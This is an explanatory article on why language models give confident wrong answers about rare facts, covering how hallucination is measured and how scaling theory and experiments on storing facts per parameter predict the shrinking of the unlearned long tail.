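# Scaling and confident errors about rare facts in language models

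## What does it mean for a model to be confidently wrong about a rare fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts. Their answers are mostly right on well-documented subjects, but on obscure ones they often give false answers in the same fluent, assured prose, so readers can't tell from the wording that an answer is false. For years, developers have improved models by making them larger and training them on more text. It is less clear how much this reduces false answers about obscure facts, and that depends partly on what one counts.

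In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, along with a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

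### How facts get into a model

A model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that then determine what the model writes. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and measure a training set by how many tokens it contains. Recent sets contain trillions.

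Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in passages of text, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by tuning it on sample conversations and ratings of its answers. This tuning influences whether the model gives an answer or says "I don't know" when the answer is uncertain.

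Neither stage includes a step where someone hands the model a list of facts to file away. A model picks up the founding year of Harvard because "1636" often follows phrases like "Harvard, founded in", and parameters that make "1636" probable in that spot predict the text better. The fact is a by-product of the prediction. (To say that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it gives the right answer when asked.)

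A language model predicts the next word just as smoothly when it lacks the relevant fact. After "the band was founded in", a year must follow, and the training text contains enough similar sentences for the model to produce a believable one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language. These are enough for it to learn spelling and bracket matching, which follow consistent patterns and which large models rarely get wrong. But a pet's birthday can't be worked out from other pets' birthdays, so the model has the date only if it appeared in the training text and the model retained it.

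Rare facts are also harder for a model to retain. According to a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a fact's average effect on the parameters is proportional to how often it appears in the training text, and later training on more common material can overwrite a weak effect. They also point out that the training objective rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. When a model has only weakly learned the right name or date, a generic continuation will often score higher than the true one.

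### The long tail

Harvard's founding year appears in encyclopaedias, news stories, brochures, court records and quiz books. The founding year of a village brass band might appear twice, say in a parish history and a scanned concert programme. Questions about the two years have the same form and equally short answers. The difference is the exposure count, the number of times a model is trained on a given fact, in any wording.

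The long tail consists of the many facts that each appear only a few times. Fact frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with a small number of facts accounting for a large share of all mentions. Tail facts need not be trivial. Badhe and colleagues include local court rules, rare diseases, the history of regions that digitised their records late, and much that people have written only in languages with little text online. They also include events after the training text ends, for which the exposure count is zero.

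Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a typical test question about a rare fact: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appear? A model without search has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. Its knowledge frontier is the level of rarity beyond which it mostly fails to give the right answer. The frontier is blurry, so a model will miss some facts well inside it and get some right well outside.

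Confident errors about rare facts matter even when a model can search the web. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs knowledge to search well, since one that does not recognise an acronym in the user's question will look for the wrong thing. A model that gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt may also never run the search.

### What counts as a confident error

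Researchers use "hallucination" for several different failures. The one relevant to rare facts is a false factual claim that a model makes from its weights. Misreading a document the user supplied is a different failure, and so is a reasoning error. DeepSeek-V3 made a reasoning error when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and they treat truth about the world as a separate matter. In their example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris Games to name the latest Summer Olympics, and it replies "Tokyo". They would not call this a hallucination, because the model reproduced its training text faithfully. The distinction helps diagnose the cause of an error,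 but the user still has a false answer, and measuring how often that happens requires checking answers for truth.

"Confident" refers to the wording of the answer. Yona and colleagues argue that a wrong answer with a fitting hedge ("possibly 1887, but I'm unsure") is a hypothesis the user can check, and that only an unhedged wrong answer should be called a hallucination. Short-answer tests, such as AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 hard factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, leave little room for hedging. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one AA-Omniscience prompt, which asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. It can then either name a year or decline to answer. If it names the wrong year after such a clear invitation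 to decline, it is fair to call the error confident.

Jackson and colleagues sort the replies into four piles: *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, with *N* for the total. Two of their measures, and a third that follows from them, are enough to describe a model's behaviour:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, *c* / *N*.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).
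- The confident-error share is the share of all questions answered wrongly, *i* / *N*.

The share of questions not answered correctly is 1 minus accuracy, or (*p* + *i* + *a*) / *N*. Multiply that by the hallucination rate, and the bracket cancels:

confident-error share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Published figures need to be read carefully because other authors use the same name for different fractions. On SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of short factual questions, the model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the remaining 52%. OpenAI's article gives its "rate of hallucination" as 26%, which is the confident-error share. For the same replies, the formula of Jackson and colleagues gives 26 out of 78, or 33%. A measure in *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator and would give 26 out of 48, or 54%.

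### A model that knows more and errs more

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 60. Model B answers 70 correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 30. Assume for simplicity that every guess is wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Confident-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 6 | 54 | 60% × 10% = 6% |
| Model B | 70 | 18 | 12 | 30% × 60% = 18% |

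Model B stores far more facts and also gives three times as many false answers. The assumption about guesses causes little error for dates and names, since a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. But on yes-or-no questions, half the guesses would be right and would count towards accuracy as if the model had stored the answers.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is real. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model of that name has an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 63% and 51%. Their confident-error shares are therefore about 7.5% and 19%.

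Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model B gives 30 more right answers than Model A and 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Model B scores higher, by 52 points to 34. Model A is better if a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably never the case in a pub quiz but surely is for a drug dose.

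The example also shows two different effects that scaling might have. It might push the knowledge frontier outward, so that fewer questions fall beyond it, or it might reduce guessing on the questions that do. Yona and colleagues similarly distinguish between expanding a model's knowledge boundary and improving its awareness of that boundary, and they think most progress so far has been in expanding the boundary.

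Raising accuracy and guessing less both lower the confident-error share, but by different amounts. If Model B keeps guessing at 60%, each ten points of added accuracy remove six points of error, so it would need 90% accuracy to match Model A's 6%. If it learns nothing new, it can reach the same 6% by cutting its guessing to 20%. On a test of very rare facts, another twenty points of accuracy may be very hard to gain.

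A model also doesn't need much knowledge to avoid guessing. OpenAI's article gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows a little Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer, which is harder. In one set of AA-Omniscience standings from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. So there is no reason to assume in advance that a larger model guesses less, and a falling error count does not by itself show whether a model knows more or guesses less.

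### How far is far enough?

Whether scaling shrinks the region of confident error "far enough" depends on how the facts are weighted. In another invented case, common facts make up 5% of all recorded facts but attract 90% of users' questions, and a model is confidently wrong on 1% of the common facts and 40% of the rare ones. The model is then confidently wrong on about 38% of all facts, but on only about 5% of questions if these are spread evenly within each group.

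The same model's confident-error share depends on how facts are weighted. Weighted by what users ask, it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%, and most people would find the model dependable most of the time. If every recorded fact counts equally, the share is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 40%, or about 38%. This is the relevant figure for anyone who hopes to use a model as a store of human knowledge, and almost all of it comes from rare facts, because most facts are rare. A specialist who spends half the working day on rare facts would get false answers to about 20% of questions.

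Many familiar tests roughly follow the first weighting. Badhe and colleagues observe that general benchmarks draw heavily on standard exams and Wikipedia trivia, which favour common facts, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. They add that a fact can be rare on the web and still be basic to a profession. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, yet audits found that similar models invented citations when asked about obscure or local jurisdictions.

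That points to a third reading, in which the errors that matter are those in high-stakes fields, however rarely anyone asks about the facts involved. Law has the best-documented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to the company Vaquill. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without introducing such errors. But the cases show that the errors get past people with a professional duty to check.

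AA-Omniscience comes closest to measuring this third reading. Its questions span six fields, including law and health, that together account for 44% of US wages. Jackson and colleagues used leading models' answers to filter the questions for difficulty, so GPT-6 Astra's 19% does not mean that one in five of its everyday answers is false.

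## If facts follow Zipf's law, how fast should scale shrink the unlearned tail?

In one simple theory, a model learns items in order from the most common to the rarest, and a larger model gets further down the list. How much the extra size helps depends on what share of people's questions are about items the model still hasn't reached. Zipf's law gives a way to calculate that share.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters or training text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It roughly follows a power law, which means that every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about the same factor.

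### From a ranked list to a power law

Michaud and colleagues assume that what a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure such as addition, and a model either has it or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow Zipf's law. Number the quanta from the most used downwards. The probability that predicting a token calls for quantum number *k* is then

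p(k) = constant × 1 / k^(1 + a)

where ^ means "to the power of". The Zipf exponent is 1 + *a*. (Earlier, *a* stood for abstentions and *N* for the number of questions. From here on, *a* belongs to the exponent and *N* is the number of parameters.) When *a* is small, frequencies fall off slowly and rare quanta make up much of the total.

Now take a model that has learned the first *n* quanta. It predicts well where those are enough and badly where the text calls for a later one. Its avoidable loss is therefore proportional to the combined probability of all the quanta it lacks, or the unlearned share for short. Adding up the probabilities from *n* onwards gives

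unlearned share ≈ constant × 1 / n^a

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters has room for ten times as many quanta. So *n* grows in proportion to *N*, and the unlearned share falls as 1 / N^a.

Suppose a model learns a quantum once its training text contains a fixed number of examples of it, τ. A training set of *D* tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of quantum *k*, so the model learns quanta up to the *n* for which D × p(n) = τ. *n* therefore grows as D^(1/(1 + a)), and the unlearned share falls as 1 / D^(a/(1 + a)).

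Increasing the text tenfold therefore shrinks the unlearned tail less than increasing the parameters tenfold. With *a* at 0.24, a quantum ten times further down the list is about 17 times rarer, so learning ten times as many quanta takes about 17 times as much text. The threshold τ doesn't affect this rate. A model that needs a thousand exposures per fact learns far fewer facts than one that needs ten, but its unlearned share shrinks by the same proportion when the text grows tenfold.

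Marcus Hutter of DeepMind had found the data exponent two years earlier. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that simply keeps a table of everything it has seen, so that one exposure is enough. After *D* examples, its chance of failing on the next question is

sum over all items of p(k) × (1 − p(k))^D

Each term is the chance that the question concerns item *k*, times the chance that none of the *D* examples included it. Most of the sum comes from items with a probability near 1/*D*, which the learner had about an even chance of seeing. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the sum falls as 1 / D^(a/(1 + a)). When Hutter simulated the learner with *a* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the curves matched the predicted exponents of 0.5 and 0.091.

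Even for this simple learner, the boundary between known and unknown facts is gradual. It misses about 37% of facts with an expected exposure count of 1 and learns about 10% of those with an expected count of 0.1.

The theory's learner also never makes a confident error, because in its basic form it returns "undefined" for any item missing from its table. If it always guessed instead, its unlearned share would be the same, but it would make many confident errors. The theory therefore describes how many questions remain unlearned, but not how often a model guesses on them. The confident-error share shrinks in proportion to the unlearned share only if the hallucination rate stays constant as models grow.

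### How much scale halves the tail

Michaud and colleagues report evidence for two values of *a*, 0.24 and 0.083. At 0.24, ten times as many parameters leave 1 / 10^0.24, or about 58%, of the unlearned share. Halving that share takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18 times as many parameters. If text is the bottleneck, halving it takes 2^(1.24/0.24), or about 36 times as much text. The factor for text is always double the factor for parameters, because its exponent, (1 + *a*)/*a*, equals 1/*a* + 1.

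At the lower value of *a*, 0.083, increasing the parameters tenfold leaves 83% of the unlearned share still unlearned. Halving that share takes about 4,200 times the parameters or 8,500 times the text. Each further halving requires the same multiplication again, so cutting the share to a quarter takes about 18 million times the parameters, compared with about 320 times at the higher value of *a*.

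These figures also assume that only one resource is scarce. In the quantization model, learning a quantum takes both room in the parameters and enough examples in the text, so a developer who has balanced the two must increase both. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Halving the unlearned share would then take about 650 times the computation with an exponent of 0.24, and about 36 million times with an exponent of 0.083.

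The exponent also affects how much remains to be learned. If the list of quanta is endless, a model that has learned the first billion has an unlearned share of about 0.6% if *a* is 0.24 and 17% if *a* is 0.083. A lower exponent therefore leaves a larger unlearned share, which also shrinks more slowly.

### Where the exponents come from

The exponent of 0.083 comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about ten million tokens of held-out text and fitted a power law to the six smallest. They left out the largest, which has 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), because it didn't fit the trend. OpenAI researchers had found a similar exponent, 0.076, in 2020, so 0.083 is reasonably well supported as a description of loss.

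The fitted exponent may be too low as an estimate of *a*. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can be certain which word comes next, and the theory concerns only the rest. A power law fitted to the total loss will fall more slowly than the avoidable part does. However, as the models saw more text during training, their loss fell with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, whereas the theory gives 0.077.

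The figure of 0.24 is much less reliable. To look for quanta directly, Michaud and colleagues took the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, and 10,000 tokens that it had predicted correctly and confidently. For each token they calculated the gradient, which is how training on that token would adjust each parameter. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because the model was probably using the same mechanism to predict them. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, group sizes fell with a Zipf exponent of about 1.24, whereas the loss measurements implied 1.08.

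They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and in a test on an artificial problem with a known exponent of 1.4, the method returned about 1.1. With an uncertainty of 0.2, *a* could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the unlearned share could take anywhere from five times the parameters to more than 30 million times. The groups also weren't facts in any obvious sense. One of the clearest was a set of places where the model continued a numbered sequence.

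Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on language models in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, with repeated passes. They then compared several formulas for the loss. In the standard one, often called the Chinchilla law, parameters and text contribute separately, so extra text lowers the loss as much for a small model as for a large one. In a formula based on quanta, a small model lacks the capacity to learn more from the extra text.

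The quanta formula fit the measurements better. Extra text helped larger models more, and the typical error of the fit was 0.013, compared with 0.027 for the standard formula. A version with a softer, more adjustable transition between the two bottlenecks reduced the error to 0.008. Its data exponent is 0.125, which implies an *a* of about 0.14, so halving the unlearned share would take 128 times the parameters or 256 times the text. The fits are good evidence that parameters and text jointly limit learning, but the models were hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and Xu and colleagues measured loss, not recall of facts.

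Text alone can also give an estimate of *a*. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) links the laws in its title by a series of proofs. Heaps' law says that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent β below 1. Hilberg's hypothesis is that a text's information content, beyond a steady amount per word, grows in a similar way. From this Dębowski derives a limit on how fast any model's loss can fall.

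The proofs use a simplified text that resembles an endless list of facts. Each token gives a fact's number and its yes-or-no value, which is set at random once and never changes. Such a text yields the same exponents as the quantization model, with 1 + *a* equal to 1/β. Researchers who ran compression programs on real text found a β of about 0.8 across languages, so *a* would be about 0.25. For more general text, the proofs give only upper limits on the exponents. OpenAI's measured exponents, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, are well below those limits.

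OpenAI's figures do conflict with the quantization model in another respect. The model predicts that the data exponent is the smaller of the two, but OpenAI found it to be the larger. Dębowski cites later experiments that found the predicted order, while Michaud and colleagues considered the published exponents too messy to settle the matter.

| Basis of the estimate | *a* | Unlearned share left after tenfold parameters | Parameters needed to halve it | Text needed to halve it |
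|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression of text (Dębowski) | 0.25 | 56% | 16 times | 32 times |
| Groups of tokens in one small model (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.24 | 58% | 18 times | 36 times |
| Loss of 20 small training runs (Xu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 72% | 128 times | 256 times |
| Loss of six Pythia models (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.083 | 83% | 4,200 times | 8,500 times |

None of these rows comes from counting which facts a model knows. Loss is an average over everything in the text, including spelling, grammar, style and arithmetic, and rare facts may contribute only a small part of it. The exponent for rare facts could be higher or lower than any of the four. With all four exponents, doubling model size shrinks the unlearned share only slightly, by about 16% even at 0.25.

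### How one samples the questions

The Zipf exponent for words in ordinary text is close to 1. At exactly 1, *a* equals zero and the formulas above fail. Frequencies proportional to 1/*k* add up to infinity on an endless list, so the list must end somewhere or the frequencies must start to fall faster, as Hutter points out.

Suppose there are 10^12 facts, and the *k*th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. The *n* most common facts then account for roughly log *n* / log 10^12 of all mentions. A model that has learned the 10^9 most common facts covers 9/12 of mentions, or 75%. With 10^10 facts it covers 10/12, or 83%. Each further tenfold increase adds about eight points. If the number of facts learned grows in proportion to model size, accuracy rises by a constant number of points each time model size is multiplied by ten, which is log-linear scaling.

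Because this list is finite, each halving of the unlearned share takes a smaller proportional increase in the number of facts learned. Cutting the share from 25% to 12.5% requires learning about 32 times as many facts, but cutting it from 12.5% to 6.25% requires fewer than six times as many.

The 75% and 83% apply only if people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them. Other ways of choosing questions give very different results for the same two models:

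| Questions chosen | Model with 10^9 facts | Model with 10^10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to mentions | 75% | 83% |
| In proportion to the square root of mentions | 3% | 10% |
| Evenly over all facts | 0.1% | 1% |
| Evenly over facts ranked from 10^9 to 10^10 | 0% | 100% |

On an even sample, the larger model's score is ten times the smaller one's, but the unlearned share falls only from 99.9% to 99%. On the last sample, which covers only the facts between the two frontiers, the same improvement raises the score from 0% to 100%.

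Real questions probably fall between the first row and the third. People seldom ask a chatbot for things they already know, so rare facts may make up a larger share of their questions than of the text. Test designers often drop questions that current models answer easily, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience. That moves the sample towards the frontier, where accuracy starts low and can climb faster with model size than it does in everyday use.

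So we can't infer *a* from a curve of accuracy against model size unless we also know how the questions were chosen. For the same models, accuracy can rise slowly with size on one valid test and quickly on another.

### Do models learn in order of frequency?

A model with limited capacity does best by learning facts strictly in order of frequency, since any other order leaves a larger share of mentions uncovered. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones, without being told which three. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law, with *a* = 0.4.

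The network learned the subtasks one by one, roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, while the average over all of them fell smoothly. But rare subtasks took less extra training than the theory implies. The loss fell over training with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with the predicted 0.29. The results therefore support the power law but not the exact relation between *a* and the speed of learning.

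Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the same pattern in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The positions in its games follow Zipf's law. In Connect Four, AlphaZero evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and are harder to analyse. Neumann and Gros also altered the Zipf exponent by changing how randomly the program chose its moves. The scaling exponent changed with it, though not in proportion.

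That is fairly strong evidence that frequency drives learning. However, the errors rose smoothly with rank, with no sudden jump at a frontier. In two other games, Oware and Checkers, certain endgame positions are unusually frequent. The largest AlphaZero models got better at these positions and worse at early positions that mattered more for winning, and they played worse overall.

In language models, the sudden jumps are rare. On most tokens, Pythia's loss improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because many quanta contribute to most predictions, but they acknowledge that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

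A second worry is that quanta may depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent and additive, when many build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) revises the theory so that the order of learning depends on how useful and how complex a quantum is, given what the network has already learned. So far the evidence for this revision comes from artificial tasks, not natural language.

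Rare facts seem to fit the original assumptions better than skills do. A person's birthday is a discrete piece of knowledge, and knowing other birthdays doesn't help a model learn it. Learning a fact can still depend on other knowledge, since a model can hardly store a brass band's founding year unless it can tell that band from others. Some facts are also partly predictable, as nationality often is from a person's name, and a model may get these right after few exposures or none.

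But facts differ from skills in how often they are useful. The rule for continuing a numbered list helps in millions of documents, while the brass band's founding year helps in two. If most facts rank far below most skills, an exponent measured over the whole range may mainly describe skills.

A single exponent may also not fit the whole list. Dębowski notes that linguists often find two regimes when they plot word frequency against rank, with a different slope in each. If *a* were 0.1 down to some rank and 0.5 beyond it, halving the unlearned share would take about 1,000 times the parameters before a model passed that rank, but only four times afterward. If the slope flattened instead, further halvings would take far more parameters than before. Loss measured so far is a poor guide to whether either change lies ahead, because it mostly reflects the common part of the list.

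### Other explanations of the power law

Scaling laws could also arise without a ranked list of facts. One alternative explanation starts from a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. A language model has to represent far more features of the text than its width, so the features overlap and interfere with each other, which researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports experiments with a small artificial model. When superposition was weak, the model represented only the most common features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the quantization model. When superposition was strong, features overlapped heavily, and the loss was close to a power law whatever their frequencies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains this geometrically.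 The typical squared overlap between two features is one divided by the model's width, and the loss falls at the same rate. If depth and width grow together, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so halving the squared overlap would take only about eight times the parameters.

This suggests that a wider model would store all of its facts with a little less interference, including the rare ones, so recall should improve gradually at many ranks at once. In the quantization model, by contrast, growth adds the next most common facts and leaves those already learned unchanged. But less interference can't help a model recall a fact it never learned in training. According to the review, a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism, and researchers should test whether measured interference predicts changes in loss. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes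 only part of the loss to interference and another part to how successive layers average out errors.

A theory based on correlations in text gives another reason why more data helps. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words far apart are only weakly correlated, so detecting the connection takes a lot of text. With more text, a model can use context from further back. They measured how quickly correlations fade with distance (exponent β, not the β of Heaps' law) and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer (exponent γ). Their formula for the data exponent is γ/(2β).

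Without being fitted to the curve of loss against data, the formula gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch on these texts closely matched both predictions. However, the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long.

This account doesn't cover how many facts a model has stored. In principle, the model's loss could fall because it uses longer context, while its knowledge of rare facts hardly improves. The numbers also don't settle which theory is right. The WikiText figure has an uncertainty of 0.025, so its range includes the 0.125 that Xu and colleagues obtained from a formula based on quanta, although they used different text.

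*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. It analyses artificial languages in which grammatical rules with Zipf frequencies build sentences layer by layer. The rule frequencies determined the scaling exponent when the task was to classify sentences, but affected only the finer details of the curve when the task was to predict the next token, as language models do in pretraining. So Zipf frequencies in the data need not set the exponent of the loss. This is a good reason not to infer the exponent for facts from a loss curve, though a grammar's reusable rules are a poor stand-in for isolated facts.

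An older explanation treats learning as interpolation. If similar inputs have similar answers, a larger model can divide the space of inputs more finely and make smaller errors. How fast the errors shrink depends on how many dimensions the data vary in. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines this explanation with quanta by using percolation, the physics of how clusters form and connect. In its theory, data form either one continuous surface, where interpolation works, or many separate clusters with power-law sizes, which a model has to learn one at a time. Interpolation may explain how models improve at style or tone, but a model can't work out a brass band's founding year that way, so isolated facts belong with the separate clusters.

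## How many exposures and how many parameters does one fact need?

Loss curves don't measure how many facts a model has learned, and counting them directly is hard because nobody has a full list of the facts in a web-sized training text or knows how often each one appears. Some researchers therefore generate records of fictional people, decide how often a model sees each record, and then count how many it can reproduce.

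### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave each invented person a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work. They picked the other details at random, so a model couldn't work out one from another. They described each person in ordinary sentences, with new wording each time, and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies. The models had roughly the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

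They measured knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick among 1,024. Identifying an employer from a list of 263 takes about 8 bits, a birth date from 67,200 possible ones takes about 16, and a whole biography without the name takes 47.6. Partial knowledge counts too. A model that gives the right employer a probability of one half is one bit short of certainty, so it has stored about seven of the eight bits.

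Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions. After Allen-Zhu and Li briefly trained them on questions and answers about half of the people in the training data, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the original sentences. Only models filled to their limit did noticeably worse on the questions.

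The figure of 2 bits per parameter held for several model designs, and it still held when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each parameter from 16 bits to 8. Rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. The figure also nearly held for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times as much after 100. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found a similar pattern when testing real mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts. The total number of parameters predicted their scores better than the number used for each token.

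### Why another experiment gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens, each from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits. They measured how much of a string a model had memorised by how many bits the model saved when used to compress it. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

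The two experiments measure different things. Every token in the random strings counts towards the total, and the model has no grammar to learn. In the biographies, only the names and details count, but the model must also use capacity to learn how the sentences work and to connect each name with its details in any wording. The 2 bits don't include that capacity. Morris and colleagues also trained for longer, with about 2,000 passes over a set of a million strings. On their largest set, which allowed fewer passes, one model stored only a little over half as much as it did on smaller sets.

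So 3.6 bits per parameter is an estimate of raw storage, and 2 bits is a better guide to how many facts a model can recall when asked. Even 2 bits is optimistic for a real model, which has to fit several languages, programming and much else into the same parameters. When Morris and colleagues replaced random strings with real text, and used more of it than a model could store, the model memorised less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns.

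### What junk text does

Most web text is of little use for learning facts. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took only an eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies. The rest were junk, drawn from biographies of a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but they stored 20 times less of this information than without the junk. More training recovered most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the models stored 3 times less after 300 exposures and 1.3 times less after 1,000.

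Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people many times did no harm. The damage came from junk containing many facts too rare to learn, and the long tail consists largely of such facts. Rare facts may therefore make somewhat less rare ones harder to learn. Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, probably because the model could then tell which text was worth memorising.

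### How a model gains and loses a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns facts during training, rather than counting the facts it knows at the end. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued training them on its usual text. Every 100 steps, for ten rounds, they added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, made here after a batch of 2,048 stretches of text.) They then tracked the probability that the model gave to the right words.

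Each exposure raised that probability within a few steps. It then fell as training moved on to other text, but not all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains added up. Forgetting slowed over time, and the retained share of the gain fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure. Exact repeats gave larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end there was little difference.

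This suggests that the spacing of exposures matters as well as their number. If each gain vanishes before the next exposure, nothing accumulates, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still lets gains accumulate the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves, and they tracked probabilities rather than whether the model would give the right answer, so the threshold is a plausible hypothesis that they didn't test directly. It also depends on the training setup, and the estimated gap was dozens of times shorter with batches a sixteenth of the usual size.

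The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. If that holds generally, a larger training set helps with rare facts because it mentions them more often, and a larger model helps because it gains more from each mention.

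In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies and found that it learned in three stages. It soon learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual. After the plateau, it started to learn who was born where. During the plateau, the model was forming the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to where the answer is due. When Zucchet and colleagues copied these connections from a trained model, the plateau disappeared.

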